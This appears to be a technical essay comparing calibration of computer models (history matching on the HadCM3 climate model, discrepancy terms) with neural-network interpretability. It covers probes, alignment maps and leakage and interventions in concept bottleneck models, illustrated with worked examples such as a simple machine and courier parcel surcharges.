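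The pattern of disagreement can also hint at what a model is missing. In the ion-channel study, the four-state model's predictions disagreed most around the spikes of current at the start of each heartbeat. In the five-state model, a channel that leaves its inactive state must pass through the open state before it closes, which produces a spike. In the four-state model, the channel can avoid the open state by passing through a state that is both inactive and closed. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the misfit. A biologist who saw the same pattern in real data would know which part of the model to examine first.

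But the noise may have its own pattern, because errors in successive measurements can be correlated and equipment can distort a recording in a regular way. The search for the best setting may also have stopped too early, which is why Shuttleworth and colleagues repeated their main optimisations 25 times from different starting points. When the data cover a narrow range, as with the single exponential, the absence of a pattern is little evidence that the model is right.

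### Estimates at the edge of their range

Modellers usually give each parameter a plausible range before they fit it. If the best value lies at one end, a value outside the range might fit better, and the parameter may be compensating for something the model leaves out. The usual error bars also become unreliable there, because Tuo and Wu's proof about their precision requires the best value to lie strictly inside the range.

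The range of values allowed for a parameter may be wrong. Physical measurements limit what a parameter can be in nature, but *Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching* (Williamson, Blaker and colleagues, 2014) questions whether a climate model that divides the world into coarse blocks must work best within those limits. Modellers have also run the fewest simulations at the edges of the range. The climate model in the study has 27 adjustable parameters, so its space of settings has 2²⁷ corners, about 134 million, and the researchers planned 10,000 runs. Many of the corners looked acceptable, which the researchers attribute mainly to a lack of runs there. They would start to suspect the limits only if the corners still looked acceptable after several more rounds of simulation.

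### When no setting is acceptable

In *history matching*, the modeller looks for settings to reject instead of searching for the best one. A modeller who rejects every setting has a reason to blame the model.

The method has to examine millions of settings, and one run of a large simulation can take days. Modellers therefore train an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the simulation's output at a new setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. They then calculate the *implausibility* of each setting θ:

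I(θ) = |z − E[f(θ)]| / √(Var[e] + Var[δ] + Var[f(θ)])

Here z is an observation and E[f(θ)] is the emulator's prediction for it. The variances under the root describe the measurement error, the discrepancy the modeller will tolerate, and the emulator's uncertainty. With several observations, the modeller usually takes the largest I. A common rule rejects any setting with I above 3, because at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. The remaining settings are "not ruled out yet". The modeller can run new simulations among them, train a better emulator and repeat the process in *waves*.

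Williamson and colleagues applied this to HadCM3, a climate model from the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre. Its standard version makes the current that circles Antarctica too strong. Oceanographers at a workshop had listed several of the model's ocean biases as known structural errors, and the researchers wanted to know whether the overly strong current was one. They define a structural error as a bias that no change of parameters can remove without introducing more serious biases.

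Volunteers ran the simulations on home computers, and more than 3,500 versions completed 120 simulated years. An earlier study had compared HadCM3 with four observations of global temperature and rainfall and rejected 56% of the possible settings. Williamson and colleagues added the strength of the current, which oceanographers had measured as 134 ± 15 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second). They took 15 as three standard deviations, so Var[e] = 25, and set Var[δ] to zero to see whether the model could match the observation with no allowance for the model's own error.

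Suppose the emulator predicts 170 sverdrups for some setting, with a standard deviation of 5. Then I = 36/√(25 + 0 + 25) = 5.1, and the modeller rejects the setting. If the modeller tolerates a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 10, I falls to 36/√150 = 2.9, and the modeller keeps the setting.

The new observation removed 90.4% of the remaining settings, but 4.3% of the original space survived, including versions the volunteers had already run. The researchers examined one of these versions that had a realistic current. It also had better winds and better salinity over most of the oceans, although it made the North Pacific more than 5°C too cold in places. They concluded that the strong current was probably a calibration error, not a structural one. When they also required a realistic sea temperature in part of the North Atlantic, the emulator still left 0.7% of the space, but they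 had no budget to check by running the model there.

Modellers had missed these settings because they usually tune one or two parameters at a time. The emulator's results suggested that with a certain cloud parameter held near its standard value, a search over the other 26 parameters would have found no acceptable settings. A modeller who made that search would have blamed the model's structure. Williamson and colleagues cite a similar case from astronomy, in which five waves of history matching found hundreds of acceptable versions of a galaxy model that researchers had thought could not match the observations.

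Rejecting every setting is therefore strong evidence against a model only if the search was wide and the emulator reliable. The result also depends on the tolerances. The mogp-emulator guide *Why Model Discrepancy?* warns that a modeller who ignores discrepancy can wrongly reject a useful model. Reading the ± 15 as one standard deviation instead of three would have allowed currents up to 45 sverdrups from the measured value. The order of the observations matters too, because matching the first ones leaves fewer settings to match the rest. HadCM3 might produce a realistic current only with an unrealistic temperature, and whether that counts as a structural error in the current depends on which of the two the modeller considers more important.

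### The error that leaves no trace in the fit

A wrong model can survive history matching, give steady estimates and leave patternless residuals. Suppose friction takes a constant share of the simple machine's work, so that leaving it out of the model only lowers the estimate of β. Every experiment then gives 0.565, the residuals contain only noise, and history matching keeps that value however small the tolerance. Of the four signs, only the range allowed for β can expose the mistake, because it can be based on knowledge from outside the fit. An engineer who knew from the machine's design that β must be at least 0.6 would see the estimate stop at that limit, whereas a range of 0 to 1 would not reveal the mistake.

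## Which parts of the calibration problem carry over to neural networks?

In calibration, a modeller adjusts a model until it matches a physical system. Similarly, a researcher explaining a network adjusts a probe or an *alignment map* until a reference theory matches the network. An alignment map is a fitted function that matches parts of the network's activations to the theory's variables. The table pairs the terms. This correspondence is an inference from the definitions in the two fields, not a published result.

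| Calibration | Explaining a network |
|---|---|
| The physical system, r(x) | The network |
| The computer model, m(x, θ) | The reference theory |
| The parameters, θ | The probe or alignment map |
| The discrepancy, δ(x) | What the network does that no setting of the map captures |
| Measurement noise, ε | None in the network's output, though the researcher's labels may contain errors |

### Explanations as estimates

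Some interpretability researchers already treat explanations as statistical estimates. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) apply this approach to *circuits*, the parts of a network responsible for a particular ability. Several incompatible circuits can meet the usual criteria equally well, and Méloux and colleagues argue that this non-identifiability shows up as high variance in the results. In support, they cite the calibration researchers Arendt and colleagues, who modelled several outputs jointly. The citation is a rare direct link between interpretability and calibration research.

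*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a more general account. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone changed a certain activation. The score of an explanation is its average error:

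L(e) = E[ D(the network's answer, the answer from e) ]

Here D measures the size of an error, and the average is over the researcher's chosen distribution of questions. The *residual risk* is the lowest score that any permitted explanation can reach. It is the nearest published match to δ, and the amount by which an explanation's score exceeds it corresponds to parameter error. But the residual risk is a single number, whereas δ is a function that shows where a model fails and in which direction.

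The paper also identifies a problem that rarely arises in calibration, a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. For example, they may treat a variable that a probe can decode as one that the network uses.

### A network that learned the simple machine

Suppose a network has learned O'Hagan's simple machine exactly, so that it outputs 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x) for any effort x. A researcher tries to explain the network with the theory y = βx. β is a constant in the theory, not a map into activations, but it has the same role because the researcher adjusts it to fit the network.

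The network always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no noise. Even so, fitting β to queries at efforts of 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.576, while fitting it to queries at efforts of 4, 5 and 6 gives 0.515. As the number of queries grows, the estimates converge to the limits in the bottom row of O'Hagan's table, which still differ from one range to another.

This happens whenever someone fits a straight line to a curve. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the slope then depends on which inputs are sampled, and that it varies from sample to sample even without noise. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a fitted quantity *well-specified* if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. This is a weaker condition than being true, since a theory that leaves out friction still gives a steady β if friction always takes the same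 share of the work.

Exact answers make it easy to reject the straight line. The network's output divided by the effort is 0.619 at x = 1 and 0.591 at x = 2. Because these ratios differ and the outputs have no noise, no value of β fits. But almost any simple theory of a real network would fail such a strict test, so researchers also need to know how large the misfit is.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, and suggests that statisticians could define the "variance explained" by a circuit. For the simple machine, that measure would make the theory look better than it is. If the queries are spread evenly over efforts from 0 to 4, the best straight line explains 99.5% of the variance in the network's output, and the residual risk, measured as squared error, is about 0.002. Over efforts from 0 to 20, the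 residual risk rises to about 0.30, roughly 150 times as large. The score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the range of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues found comparable variation in gpt2-small, a small language model. In one task, the model has to identify the indirect object in a short narrative, the person who receives something. They measured how much each connection in the network contributes by swapping activations between an original input and an altered one. The measurements were exact, yet the importance of a connection varied widely from one input to the next. An average importance score, like β, therefore describes a particular set of inputs. The variation doesn't show that the idea of a circuit is wrong, because there may be good reason for a connection to matter in some sentences and not in others.

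### What exact access adds

The engineer with the real machine can only measure its output, with some noise. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe a neural network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. They compare these researchers to a physicist who could measure and manipulate every atom at will.

This precision can help researchers estimate physical parameters. At an effort of 0.01, the network's output divided by the effort is 0.6497, almost exactly the true efficiency of 0.65. On the real machine, noise would swamp such a small reading. But the researcher has to know that friction disappears at low effort, and can't learn this from the network's outputs.

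Intervening inside a network can also rule out explanations that observing its outputs cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network reads X, which is 0 or 1, copies it to two internal nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. One could explain its behaviour by A alone, by B alone, or by both. Setting either node alone to 0 leaves the output equal to X, so all three explanations pass the usual test of whether a circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, whereas the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A.

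In this respect, networks are easier to study than most physical systems. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them exactly. But the example works because its designer knew which interventions would distinguish the explanations. In a large network, where backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, finding those interventions is an open problem.

### Maps that absorb the discrepancy

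The theory y = βx has one adjustable number, and the climate model HadCM3 has 27. A linear probe has one for each activation in the layer, so it can have thousands, and a nonlinear map can have far more.

Suppose the researcher lets β vary with effort. If β(x) = 0.65 / (1 + 0.05x), then y = β(x)·x matches the network perfectly and leaves no discrepancy, because the friction is now part of β(x). The researcher could fit any network that outputs zero at zero effort this way, by setting β(x) to the output divided by x. Since the theory rules out almost nothing, a perfect fit is hardly evidence for it.

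Calibration researchers sometimes let parameters vary on purpose. *Nonparametric Functional Calibration of Computer Models* (2016) does this partly because the way a parameter varies can reveal a relationship that the model lacks. An engineer who plotted β(x) would see it fall as effort rose, and might think of friction. Myhill, Martinez and Russcher (2026), in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models*, write each parameter as

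θ*(x) = θ⁰ + κ(x)

where θ⁰ is a trusted estimate and κ(x) is a correction that the prior pulls towards zero unless the data demand otherwise. They recommend checking how the results change with the strength of that pull, so that κ does not absorb errors that belong to the model itself. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't escape the basic limits of identifiability.

A discrepancy that fitted parameters have absorbed is probably harder to notice in a network, since nobody can read friction off thousands of probe weights as they could off a plot of β(x). Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive probe can be accurate by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain no information about the property. Flexible alignment maps can pass swapping tests on networks that do not implement the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing causal-abstraction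 methods can in general produce explanations even for random networks. The concept predictions in a bottleneck model can also carry information that does not belong to the concepts, which researchers call leakage.

One remedy is to restrict the map, for example to linear probes, but a correct theory may then fail because the network stores the variable in a form that the map cannot recover. Restricting the map therefore requires an assumption about the network, much as choosing a prior on δ requires an assumption about a physical system.

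Researchers can also measure how much a map achieves without training, by fitting it to a network of the same design with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes such a test on BERT, an older language model, using probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies. A random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, so the probes may have learned to judge sentiment themselves. Their accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT had learned to compute sentiment, though the result doesn't prove that BERT ignores it. An engineer has no equivalent test, since nobody can build a hundred machines from the same parts with their workings scrambled.

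### When a probe has a true value

β is a physical parameter of the simple machine because the machine has an efficiency whether or not anyone fits a line to it. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and that direction has a true value only if the network stores the variable along some direction and uses it. Otherwise the weights are tuning parameters. They are whatever values decode the label best, and a researcher who treats them as the network's own representation is mistaking a tuning parameter for a physical one.

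For example, a network might learn the simple machine's curve as a formula with 0.65 stored somewhere inside it, or it might memorise many points and interpolate between them. Either way, the outputs could be the same and the slope at the origin would be 0.65, but the interpolating network would have no stored efficiency for a probe to find.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how closely a probe's direction matches what a model uses. They applied an existing truthfulness probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 patterns, then ranked the patterns by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 patterns were in the top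 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then removed patterns and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 patterns that ranked highly on both lists changed it for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. Removing the probe-only patterns had the largest effect on the probe's reading. On statements that the researchers had not used for the rankings, the difference was smaller: removing the patterns on both lists changed the answer for 12% of statements, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only patterns.

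So this probe's direction is partly physical, because it includes some patterns that the model relies on, and partly tuning, because it includes many that mainly help the probe. The result comes from one probe on one model, and the autoencoder reconstructs the activations only approximately, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

### Two fits

In the correspondence above, the network stands in for the world, so even a perfect calibration method would show only whether the theory describes the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related distinction between explaining a network and explaining its results in a field such as medicine, and they treat the field as secondary.

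A researcher who wants to blame a poor fit on a false theory therefore has to make two comparisons, one between the theory and the network and one between the theory and the world. If N(x) is the network's output, the two are related by

r(x) − m(x) = [r(x) − N(x)] + [N(x) − m(x)]

The left side is the theory's error about the world. The first bracket is the network's error about the world, and the second is the theory's misfit to the network. A researcher can find the second bracket exactly by querying the network, but finding the first requires observations of the world. The comparison with the world doesn't involve the probe's weights, so improving the probe cannot reduce the theory's error.

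The equation covers only final predictions. When Claude and the school method both give the right sum, every term is zero, even though Claude adds in a different way. A comparison between a theory and a network must also include the steps inside the network.

At an effort of 4, the straight-line theory with β = 0.65 predicts 2.60 and the network outputs 2.17, a misfit of −0.43. If the machine also delivers 2.17, the network is right and the theory is wrong about the machine. But if the machine has no friction and delivers 2.60, and the network learned its curve from faulty instruments, the theory is right and the network is wrong. The misfit and the network's answers to every query are the same in both cases.

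## What does a concept bottleneck do when its concepts leave something out?

A concept bottleneck model has to reach its answer through human-chosen concepts. If the list of concepts lacks something the task needs, the network often passes the missing information through the concepts it has. It then doesn't make the extra mistakes we would expect from an incomplete list, so we get no warning that something is missing.

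### Training and correcting a bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues divided the network into an encoder g, which predicts the concepts from the input, ĉ = g(x), and a head f, which predicts the answer from those predictions, ŷ = f(ĉ). In one of their tests, the inputs were photographs of birds from 200 species, and the concepts were 112 yes-or-no traits, such as whether the wings are black.

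Each training example contains an input x, its true concepts c and the right answer y. In *independent* training, g learns to predict c from x while f learns separately to predict y from the true c. In *sequential* training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. In *joint* training both parts learn together by minimising

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c)

where L_Y penalises wrong answers, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ close to zero, the result is almost an ordinary network. The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of the test birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 17.5% for an ordinary network.

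The main attraction of the design is that a user can *intervene*. If the model predicts a concept incorrectly, the user can correct its value, and the head recomputes the answer. When Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true concept labels, accuracy usually improved. But in one jointly trained model for grading knee X-rays (λ = 0.01), replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The head apparently depended on something in the predicted values other than the concepts.

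### When a set of concepts is complete

A set of concepts is *complete* for a task if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here Y is the answer, X is the input and C is the true concepts. The left side is the *conditional mutual information*, H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C), where H measures uncertainty in bits. If it is zero, someone who knows the concepts learns nothing more about the answer from the photograph.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a clearly incomplete set of concepts. The task is to sort small pictures into ten equally common types of clothing and accessories, but the eight concepts divide those types into only six groups, such as "tops" (T-shirts, pullovers and shirts) and "shoes" (sandals, sneakers and ankle boots). The best strategy with the concepts alone is to name one type from each group, which is right for six of the ten types,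 or 60% of the time. Identifying one type out of ten takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information. The concepts leave log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits unsettled for six of the types and none for the other four, an average of 0.95 bits.

Incomplete concept sets are probably the usual case. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that labelling concepts is expensive and that designers can't easily foresee every concept a task will need. Even the 112 bird traits are complete partly because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same traits, and each species ended up with its own profile.

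### Leakage

On the clothing task, the true concepts allow at most 60% accuracy. An ordinary jointly trained bottleneck reached 91.2%, and it predicted the concepts themselves with 96.7% accuracy. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its accuracy on the task fell to 60%. The predicted values had therefore contained information that the true concepts lack.

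This is possible because most bottlenecks give the head a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, not a yes or no. Suppose a courier adds £9 to the price of a heavy parcel and £1 to the price of a fragile one, and a network whose only concept is "heavy" has to predict the surcharge from a photograph. Let c = 1 if the parcel is heavy and u = 1 if it is fragile, so the surcharge is y = 9c + u. The network can get every surcharge right by predicting ĉ = 0.9c + 0.1u and multiplying by ten. Light parcels get a value of 0 or 0.1 and heavy ones 0.9 or 1, so the rounded values correctly identify every heavy parcel. But if a worker sees 0.9 for a heavy, sturdy parcel and sets it to 1, the predicted surcharge rises from the correct £9 to £10.

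This is *leakage*, information carried by a concept's representation beyond what the concept's true value contains. Researchers distinguish *task leakage*, in which the predicted concept contains too much information about the answer, from *inter-concept leakage*, in which it contains too much about another concept:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)  (task leakage)

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)  (inter-concept leakage)

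Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these inequalities into scores. Their score for task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

If the four kinds of parcel are equally common, identifying the surcharge takes 2 bits. The true value of "heavy" gives one of them and the leaky prediction gives both, so the score is 0.5. The inter-concept score compares two predicted concepts in the same way, after dividing each mutual information by the geometric mean of the two concepts' entropies.

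Concept accuracy cannot replace such a score. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the answers almost perfectly. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the first model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the second did 67 percentage points worse. Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between the task-leakage score and this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

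An incomplete concept set is one cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues also attribute it to weak training on the concepts, representations that can hold more information than the concept itself, and a head too simple for the true relation between concepts and answer. A *hard* bottleneck, which trains the two parts independently and rounds each concept to 0 or 1, has no leakage by construction, but it loses accuracy when the concept set is incomplete.

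The resemblance to calibration is an inference from the algebra. Let m(c) be the best prediction from the true concepts, and r(x) the best prediction from the whole input. The difference, δ(x) = r(x) − m(c), is what the concepts leave out. In the simple machine, letting the efficiency β vary with effort gave a perfect fit because β absorbed the friction. A predicted concept also varies with the input, so it can absorb δ(x) in the same way. The model then fits well because its predicted concepts carry the missing information, and the value it predicts for "heavy" no longer measures heaviness.

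### A residual channel

Designers can also give the missing information a path of its own. In a model with a *residual channel*, the answer is ŷ = f(ĉ, z), where the network computes z from the input without any concept labels. Koh and colleagues suggested this for incomplete sets, but warned that the channel "might also be implicitly reasoning about that concept". That is the difficulty Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term has, and the parcels show why. Suppose the head computes

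ŷ = aĉ + z

The network can set z = (9 − a)ĉ + u for any number a, and the prediction will still be 9ĉ + u. If a = 9, the residual contains only fragility, as the designers hoped. If a = 0, the prediction comes entirely from the residual, so a worker who corrects "heavy" doesn't change it. Because these models all make the same predictions, no collection of photographs and surcharges can distinguish them.

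Experimental results are consistent with the algebra. Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly switched off the residual channel during training and measured how much of the model's predictive power came from the concepts. Switching it off more often raised the concepts' share, but accuracy with incomplete concept sets hardly changed, even when the channel was off nearly all the time. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on the concepts rather than the residual.

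One remedy is to remove from the residual whatever the concepts already contain. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of doing this. The approach resembles Plumlee's requirement that the discrepancy be orthogonal to the model's sensitivity, and it should have the same weakness. Suppose 70% of heavy parcels are fragile but only 20% of light ones. Fragility is then correlated with weight, so a residual that must be uncorrelated with weight cannot contain fragility itself. The best-fitting value of a becomes 9.5, because it now includes the extra £0.50 that heavy parcels cost on average for being fragile more often. That value is fine for prediction, but it isn't the courier's charge for weight.

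### The case for some leakage

Until recently, most researchers treated leakage as a fault to remove. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) calls it the "most fundamental drawback" of models trained on labelled concepts. Parisini and colleagues illustrate the concern with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover. If the network encodes information about spread in its value for the grade, a doctor can't see what the recommendation is based on, and correcting the grade also changes that information. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that task leakage can be useful if designers control it, but that inter-concept leakage is always undesirable.

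Espinosa Zarlenga rejects the goal of removing all leakage. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and few people will use it. Nor can such a model fully explain the right answer, since part of the explanation lies outside its vocabulary. The sensible aim is then *benign* leakage, which supplies the missing information without spoiling the concepts. To define it, Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ. There are two conditions:

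I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)  (sufficiency)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)  (localisation)

The subscript −i means "all the concepts except i". Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain all the information that the task needs and the concepts lack. Localisation requires that the part a user can correct give the head as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term, L_int, to the training objective. L_int is the task loss when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. Under idealised assumptions, minimising it is equivalent to maximising I(Y; R | C), so it promotes sufficiency. Localisation is harder to train for directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because training tends to favour simple solutions, and using the existing copy of a concept is simpler than encoding a second one elsewhere.

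The parcel example suggests another reason why the term helps. With z = (9 − a)ĉ + u, the prediction after a correction is wrong by (9 − a)(ĉ − c). If the network always recognises heavy parcels, this error is zero for every a, so L_int is the same for all the models. But if the network sometimes gets the weight wrong, L_int is smallest at a = 9. The true concept labels give the head information that was missing from the photograph, so they have the same role as outside knowledge of friction in calibration.

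Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs, keeping 22 of the 112 traits. The test compared an independently trained bottleneck, which had almost no leakage, with a model that had a residual channel of 500 units and was trained with L_int. The model with the residual channel identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for the independent bottleneck, and responded well to corrections. It also predicted the traits about as well, with an average ROC-AUC of 93.65% compared with 93.90% for the independent bottleneck. ROC-AUC is the chance that a bird with a trait gets a higher score for it than a bird without.

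Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two heads used the traits by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in each head. The two models' lists shared 4.31 inputs on average. Two strict bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, and a residual model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the strict bottleneck.

This is good evidence that a large residual channel need not displace the concepts, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the predictions. Five hundred small weights can together have a large effect without any of them reaching the top five. Some of the resemblance is also built in, because L_int trains the head on true concepts, as independent training does.

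### Corrections that do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga conceded that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections, since these also depend on how the head uses its inputs. In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga among them, proved how badly a correction can go wrong. They define the *intervention harm* of correcting a set of concepts S as

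η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average loss after those corrections and R_∅ the average loss with none. A positive value means that the true concepts made the predictions worse. Their theorem is that this harm can be as large as one likes even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes.

The parcels can illustrate the example constructed in the proof. Suppose the courier now charges £1 for a heavy parcel and £10 for a fragile one, and all four kinds are equally common. The residual stores fragility indirectly. Its value is "same" if the network predicts heavy and the parcel is fragile, or predicts light and the parcel is sturdy, and "different" otherwise. The head can combine the concept and the residual to compute whether the parcel is fragile.

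Now suppose the network misclassifies a light, fragile parcel as heavy. The residual is "same", so the head correctly treats the parcel as fragile and predicts £11, which is £1 too much. A worker then corrects "heavy" to "light". The residual is still "same", so the head now treats the parcel as sturdy and predicts £0, which is £10 too little.

If the network misjudges the weight of 1% of parcels, correcting them all raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. With a charge of £100 for fragility, the error would rise to 100. The size of the charge does not affect the two conditions. With either charge, localisation is exact and the residual falls short of sufficiency by 0.08 of a bit out of 1.

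The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, and in this example L_int would penalise the model heavily. To test trained models, Verghese and colleagues built 80 sets of 50 bird traits, trained models with a residual channel on each set, and corrected the traits one at a time in 512 random orders. Without L_int, correcting all 50 traits raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, as intended.

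But a user will rarely check 50 traits, and L_int only considers what happens when all of them are right. Along the way, 91.2% of the orders passed through a stage at which the model did worse than with no corrections at all. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a second term,

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))]

where ℓ(S) is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. The term is zero when a correction helps or changes nothing, and positive when it does harm. During training, the program samples different sets S and different next concepts. It does not let this term alter the concept predictions, so the residual and the head have to adapt. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

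The percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase in average loss above one hundred-millionth. With L_int alone, the worst stage raised the loss by 0.0054 on average, which lowers the probability the model gave to the right species by about half a percent (from 0.600 to 0.597, say). The second term cut that increase to 0.0004. These are averages over all the test photographs, though, and a correction could raise the loss much more on a single photograph.

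### Letting the residual respond

In the parcel example, the worker's correction does harm because the residual stays the same. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also from October, designed a model in which it can change. For each input, the network predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept values and the residual values, including how they vary together. When a user corrects the concepts, the expected residual moves from μ_r to

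μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

Here z_c contains the corrected concept values and μ_c the predicted ones. Σ_cc describes how the concepts vary with one another, and Σ_rc describes how the residual varies with the concepts. For the misjudged parcel, such an update could in principle turn "same" into "different", and the head would then correctly predict £10.

With 22 bird traits and 20 residual units, the model identified 68.2% of the birds before any corrections, and more than 90% once all the traits were correct. It still needed a version of L_int to benefit from corrections. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged the residual to 500 units and left that term out, correcting the traits hardly changed the accuracy, as in a parcel model with a = 0. The improvement with L_int is an average over random corrections, so some orders of correction could still be harmful, like those Verghese and colleagues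 found. Correcting the concepts also changes the residual only if the network has learned a strong enough link between them.

### What a gap in accuracy reveals

A strict bottleneck can be inaccurate because its concepts leave something out or because it predicts those concepts wrongly. The difference in accuracy between a strict bottleneck and one with a residual channel can therefore reflect both causes. On the birds, this difference was 26 points for Espinosa Zarlenga's two models. Comparing the strict bottleneck with a classifier that receives the true concepts separates the two causes. The clothing results in the table come from Kalampalikis and colleagues, and the others from Marcou and colleagues.

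| Concepts available | Strict bottleneck | Classifier given the true concepts | Bottleneck with a residual channel | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| Animals, 9 of 85 | 68.2% | 76.2% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Birds, 22 of 112 | 47.9% | 84.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |

For clothing and animals, the residual channel raises accuracy well above what the true concepts allow, so it must be using information that they lack. For birds, though, the 22 traits would be enough for 84.9% if the network could recognise them reliably, and the strict bottleneck falls 37 points short because it can't. The residual model's 68.2% and Espinosa Zarlenga's 73.31% are both below 84.9%, so the whole advantage of each could come from extra information about the same 22 traits. Marcou and colleagues' model exceeds 90% once the traits are all correct, so the traits do leave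 something out, but the gap before corrections is a poor guide to how much.

The ceiling may be too low, because the classifiers in the table are linear and a more flexible one might do better with the same concepts. For the clothing, though, counting the groups shows that 60% is a real limit. The bird ceiling may also be too high for any model that has only the photograph, because the "true" traits come from a majority vote over the species and can include a wing colour that the photograph doesn't show.

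When a model exceeds a reliable ceiling, the input must contain useful information beyond the concepts, but that information may not belong in any theory of the subject. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network had relied more on the backgrounds, so its error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for a jointly trained bottleneck. A residual channel could have used the backgrounds too. That would have raised accuracy on birds with their usual backgrounds, and an ornithologist might have looked for a missing trait that doesn't exist.

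The absence of a gap doesn't prove that a model has learned its concepts well, either. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that reach high accuracy with badly learned concepts. This can happen even when the designers supply the correct head in advance.

### What a harmful correction reveals

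Harmful corrections suggest that the concept set is incomplete, but they can have other causes. Verghese and colleagues found that corrections on the bird data did more harm when the chosen traits left more of the task unexplained. They found the same in a simulation adapted from the work on concept frustration, a clash between a network's representations and an incomplete set of human concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga likewise found that corrections had little or no effect on several leaky models, or harmed them, when the models used 22 traits, but helped when they used all 112.

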